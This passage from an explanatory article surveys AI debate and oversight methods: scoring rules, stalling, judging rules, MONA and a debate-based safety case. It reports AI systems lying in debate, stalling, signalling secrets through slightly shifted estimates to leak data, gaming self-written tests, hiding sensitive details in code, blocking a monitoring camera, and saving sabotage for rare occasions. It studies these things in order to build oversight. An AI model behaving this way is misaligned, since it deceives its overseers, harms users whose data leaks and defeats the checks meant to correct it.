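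The paper also proves that no protocol can do much better if human judgement is a black box. When every step has sensitivity at least ρ and the questions at the bottom are all different, a checker with an error probability of at most ε needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d judgements. In the example, a 5% error rate requires at least 922 judgements, counting those obtained by either Bob or the judge. Doubly-efficient debate could reduce the judge's share to a single question, but the debaters' work would then grow with the size of the whole tree.

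The new protocol's guarantee holds for each question, while the guarantee for prover–estimator debate holds on average over many questions. In the new protocol, honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. In prover–estimator debate, Bob's winning strategy can depend on Alice's in complicated ways, which is likely to make training harder.

| Protocol | What the designers fix in advance | What the judge checks | When the debaters receive points |
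|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 debate | the number and length of statements | the whole exchange | at the end |
| Doubly-efficient debate | a bound on the length of the computation | the stated midpoints and one step | at the end |
| Prover–estimator debate | the number of levels and of subclaims per level | consistency in each round, and one final claim | in every round |
| The 2026 protocol with random choice of subclaims | the number of levels and a limit on sensitivity | sensitivity at each level, and one final claim | at the end, or when Alice breaks a rule |

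### Points for every statement

A single verdict at the end can encourage a debater who has lied once to keep lying, since defending the lie is the only way left to win. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Abram Demski proposes scoring each statement instead. After every turn, the human assesses the new statement as if nobody will refute it. If it seems to refute the previous statement, the speaker gains 1 point and the opponent loses 2. Either debater may concede, and otherwise the debate ends with some probability after each turn.

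In Demski's example, one AI suggests spending a $100 bill on a kitten. The second AI objects that the user might have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten, and the second concedes. Both end with a score of −1, so the totals don't identify a winner. The scoring is meant to give each AI an incentive to be honest on every turn, whatever happened earlier.

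Suppose a debater tells a lie that the human believes at first, and an opponent is ready to refute it on the next turn. The lie gains 1 point when the human believes it and loses 2 if it is refuted. If the debate ends before the refutation with probability p, the lie scores 1 − 2(1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average. This is negative when p is below 1/2, while conceding scores 0. If the penalty were 1 point instead of 2, the average would be p, and lying would score better than conceding whenever p is above 0. This is why Demski does not use zero-sum scores.

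This argument assumes that the opponent can always refute a lie and that the liar can't convincingly answer back. Demski later admitted that if a dishonest debater can always find another convincing reply, a human judge can't tell an honest equilibrium from a dishonest one. He also admitted that he hadn't given much of an argument for non-zero-sum scores. Honest debaters would also concede at the first opportunity, which leaves little training data from the later stages of a debate.

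### When a refutation arrives late

None of the protocols described here discounts later points. Discounting the final verdict changes nothing if every debate has the same length, because it multiplies all payoffs by the same number. If the length can vary, a discounted loss shrinks with each extra turn, so the losing side has a reason to stall.

Discounting does more damage when debaters receive points in every round. Suppose a debater gains 1 point immediately for a lie and loses 2 points when the opponent refutes it d turns later. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the penalty is worth 2 × 0.99^d points at the time of the lie. This is less than 1 when d is at least 69, so the debater gains overall from a lie that takes 69 or more turns to refute. Other values of γ below 1 only change this threshold, as expected for a continuous score.

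Ending the debate at random has the same effect on average. With a 1% chance of stopping after each turn, a refutation that needs 69 more turns arrives half the time. To deter every lie, the penalty would have to grow with the delay, exceeding 23,000 points for a refutation 1,000 turns later. No fixed maximum penalty is enough if debates can be arbitrarily long.

In prover–estimator debate, the available reward grows by a factor of ρ each round, which is the opposite of discounting. Each time the debate moves down a level, Bob can spread an error in his first estimate over more subclaims, making it up to ρ times smaller. The growing rewards cancel this out, so Alice earns roughly as much for exposing an error late as early. For ρ = 4 and five levels, the final human judgement has 1,024 times the weight of the first round. With a discount factor of 0.9 instead, exposing a thinly spread error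 at the end could earn Alice less than a thousandth of what she would earn by exposing it at the start.

### Stalling and the effect of longer debates

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, study a simple model in which debaters can stall. The world has infinitely many features, and each argument truthfully reveals one of them. The judge reads N arguments from each side, then forms the best estimate of the answer from the revealed features. The debater whose answer is closer to this estimate wins.

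For example, let six features each be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the correct answer be 1 if their sum is odd and 0 if it is even. The judge's estimate stays at 1/2 until all six features are known. If each side has five arguments, an honest debater can reveal only five of the six, and an opponent who answers "1/2" can win by spending all five turns on irrelevant features. With six arguments each, the honest debater can reveal all six and stalling fails, but the judge has to read twelve arguments to learn six facts. If the answer depends on infinitely many features in this way, no finite number of arguments is enough.

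A judge can also identify the stronger side without adding rounds. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) considers debates in which both sides move once, simultaneously, under a rule the judge announces in advance. In its example, two economists argue about whether minimum-wage increases are associated with higher or lower productivity. One side has 32 supporting cases and the other has 8, but the politician judging them has time for only four from each.

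One of their rules is to publish a random ranking of all possible arguments and choose the side that makes the higher-ranked one. If each economist could cite a single case, the side with fewer cases would win 8 times out of 40, or 20% of the time. With four cases each, the sides have 35,960 and 70 possible sets to choose from, and the side with fewer cases wins only about 0.2% of the time. This works because the side with more evidence has more ways to satisfy an arbitrary rule. The rule doesn't help if the side with fewer cases has the better ones. Finding a rule that always picks the right side, or even telling whether one exists, is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves it quickly in general.

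Experiments also give some idea of how length affects accuracy. In a four-pixel version of the 2018 test with handwritten digits, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%. Going from four pixels to six improved accuracy by 11.2 percentage points without debate but only 3.7 with it, probably because the debaters had already chosen the most informative pixels.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used three-round debates about passages that the judges could not read. Judges that were weaker language models answered 76% of the questions correctly and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without debate. These comparisons show the benefit of debate, but not how much each extra round contributes.

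Longer debates can also reveal information that the judge never asked for. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses the version of doubly-efficient debate in which Alice estimates probabilities. At K = 1, the judge accepts an estimate if it is within 1/600 of the raters' average. Alice can therefore move her estimates slightly up or down to signal a secret and still win with a correct answer. The paper shows that even if each round reveals very little, the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

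Such a debate about the service agent could reach the right verdict and still leak a customer's data. Holland and colleagues suggest comparing Alice's estimates with human judgement over several consecutive rounds, which makes a persistent bias easier to detect. They present this only as a way to limit one kind of leak.

### Approval for each step

Demski's scores depend only on a statement and the reply to it, so a debater has little reason to plan many turns ahead. *MONA*, short for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval" (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), uses a similar idea to train agents.

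Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the later rewards it leads to, so an agent can learn a plan whose early steps look harmless but allow it to cheat later. MONA trains each action only on its immediate reward and an overseer's opinion of how useful it will be in the long run. Since later rewards don't affect the action's score, the agent has no incentive to set up a trick that the overseer would not approve of.

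Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in three settings:

- A language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training led it to write tests that were easy to pass.
- A language model handled loan applications in two steps. Ordinary training led it to pass on a sensitive detail about the applicant in code.
- An agent in a grid world was supposed to push one box into a hole, while a camera watched for extra boxes. Ordinary training led it to block the camera and push in more.

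MONA prevented the multi-step cheating in all three settings, without the overseer having to detect it. But it can't prevent cheating that takes a single step, and the agent may miss a good plan if the overseer doesn't see the value of the plan's first step.

Approving every step also doesn't guarantee that an endless play meets its goal. Suppose the service agent proposes to idle now and answer at the next step. The delay is harmless, so a reasonable overseer might approve. If the agent makes the same proposal at every step, the overseer could approve each one and the agent would never answer. A deadline would prevent this, but it would also change the goal.

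### From an error rate to a long deployment

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline how a company could use debate to argue that an AI system is safe to deploy. Their example is an agent that does AI research inside the company and could sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. The argument rests on four claims:

- Training has made the agent good at the debate game.
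- An agent that is good at the game is mostly honest.
- The agent will not become much less honest during deployment.
- The deployment can tolerate some errors.

"Mostly honest" means the error rate is low but not zero. Suppose the agent errs once in 10,000 steps on average, and errors at different steps are independent. The chance of 100,000 steps without an error is 0.9999¹⁰⁰,⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00005.

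Errors may not be independent, and we can learn little about how they cluster from the average rate alone. An average of one error in 10,000 steps could come from frequent small failures across many deployments. It could also come from one deployment in 10,000 going wrong at every step while the other 99.99% have no errors.

Buhl and colleagues respond by limiting the argument to low-stakes settings, where it takes many errors to cause serious harm. For example, if a false research result wastes a day and someone later corrects it, ten such results in 100,000 steps may be acceptable. The developer also continues to train the agent with debate during deployment to try to keep its error rate from rising.

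This reply depends on how quickly the developer finds errors. Suppose debates review a random 1% of the agent's steps and catch every error they review. If the agent makes one error per 10,000 steps, it will make about ten in 100,000 steps, and there is a 90% chance that the debates will review none of them. An agent that saved its errors for rare, important occasions would be even harder to correct.

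Further training also can't undo an irreversible action. Ten unhelpful replies in 100,000 steps might be tolerable for the service agent, but ten leaks would not be, because retraining the agent does not recover the leaked data.
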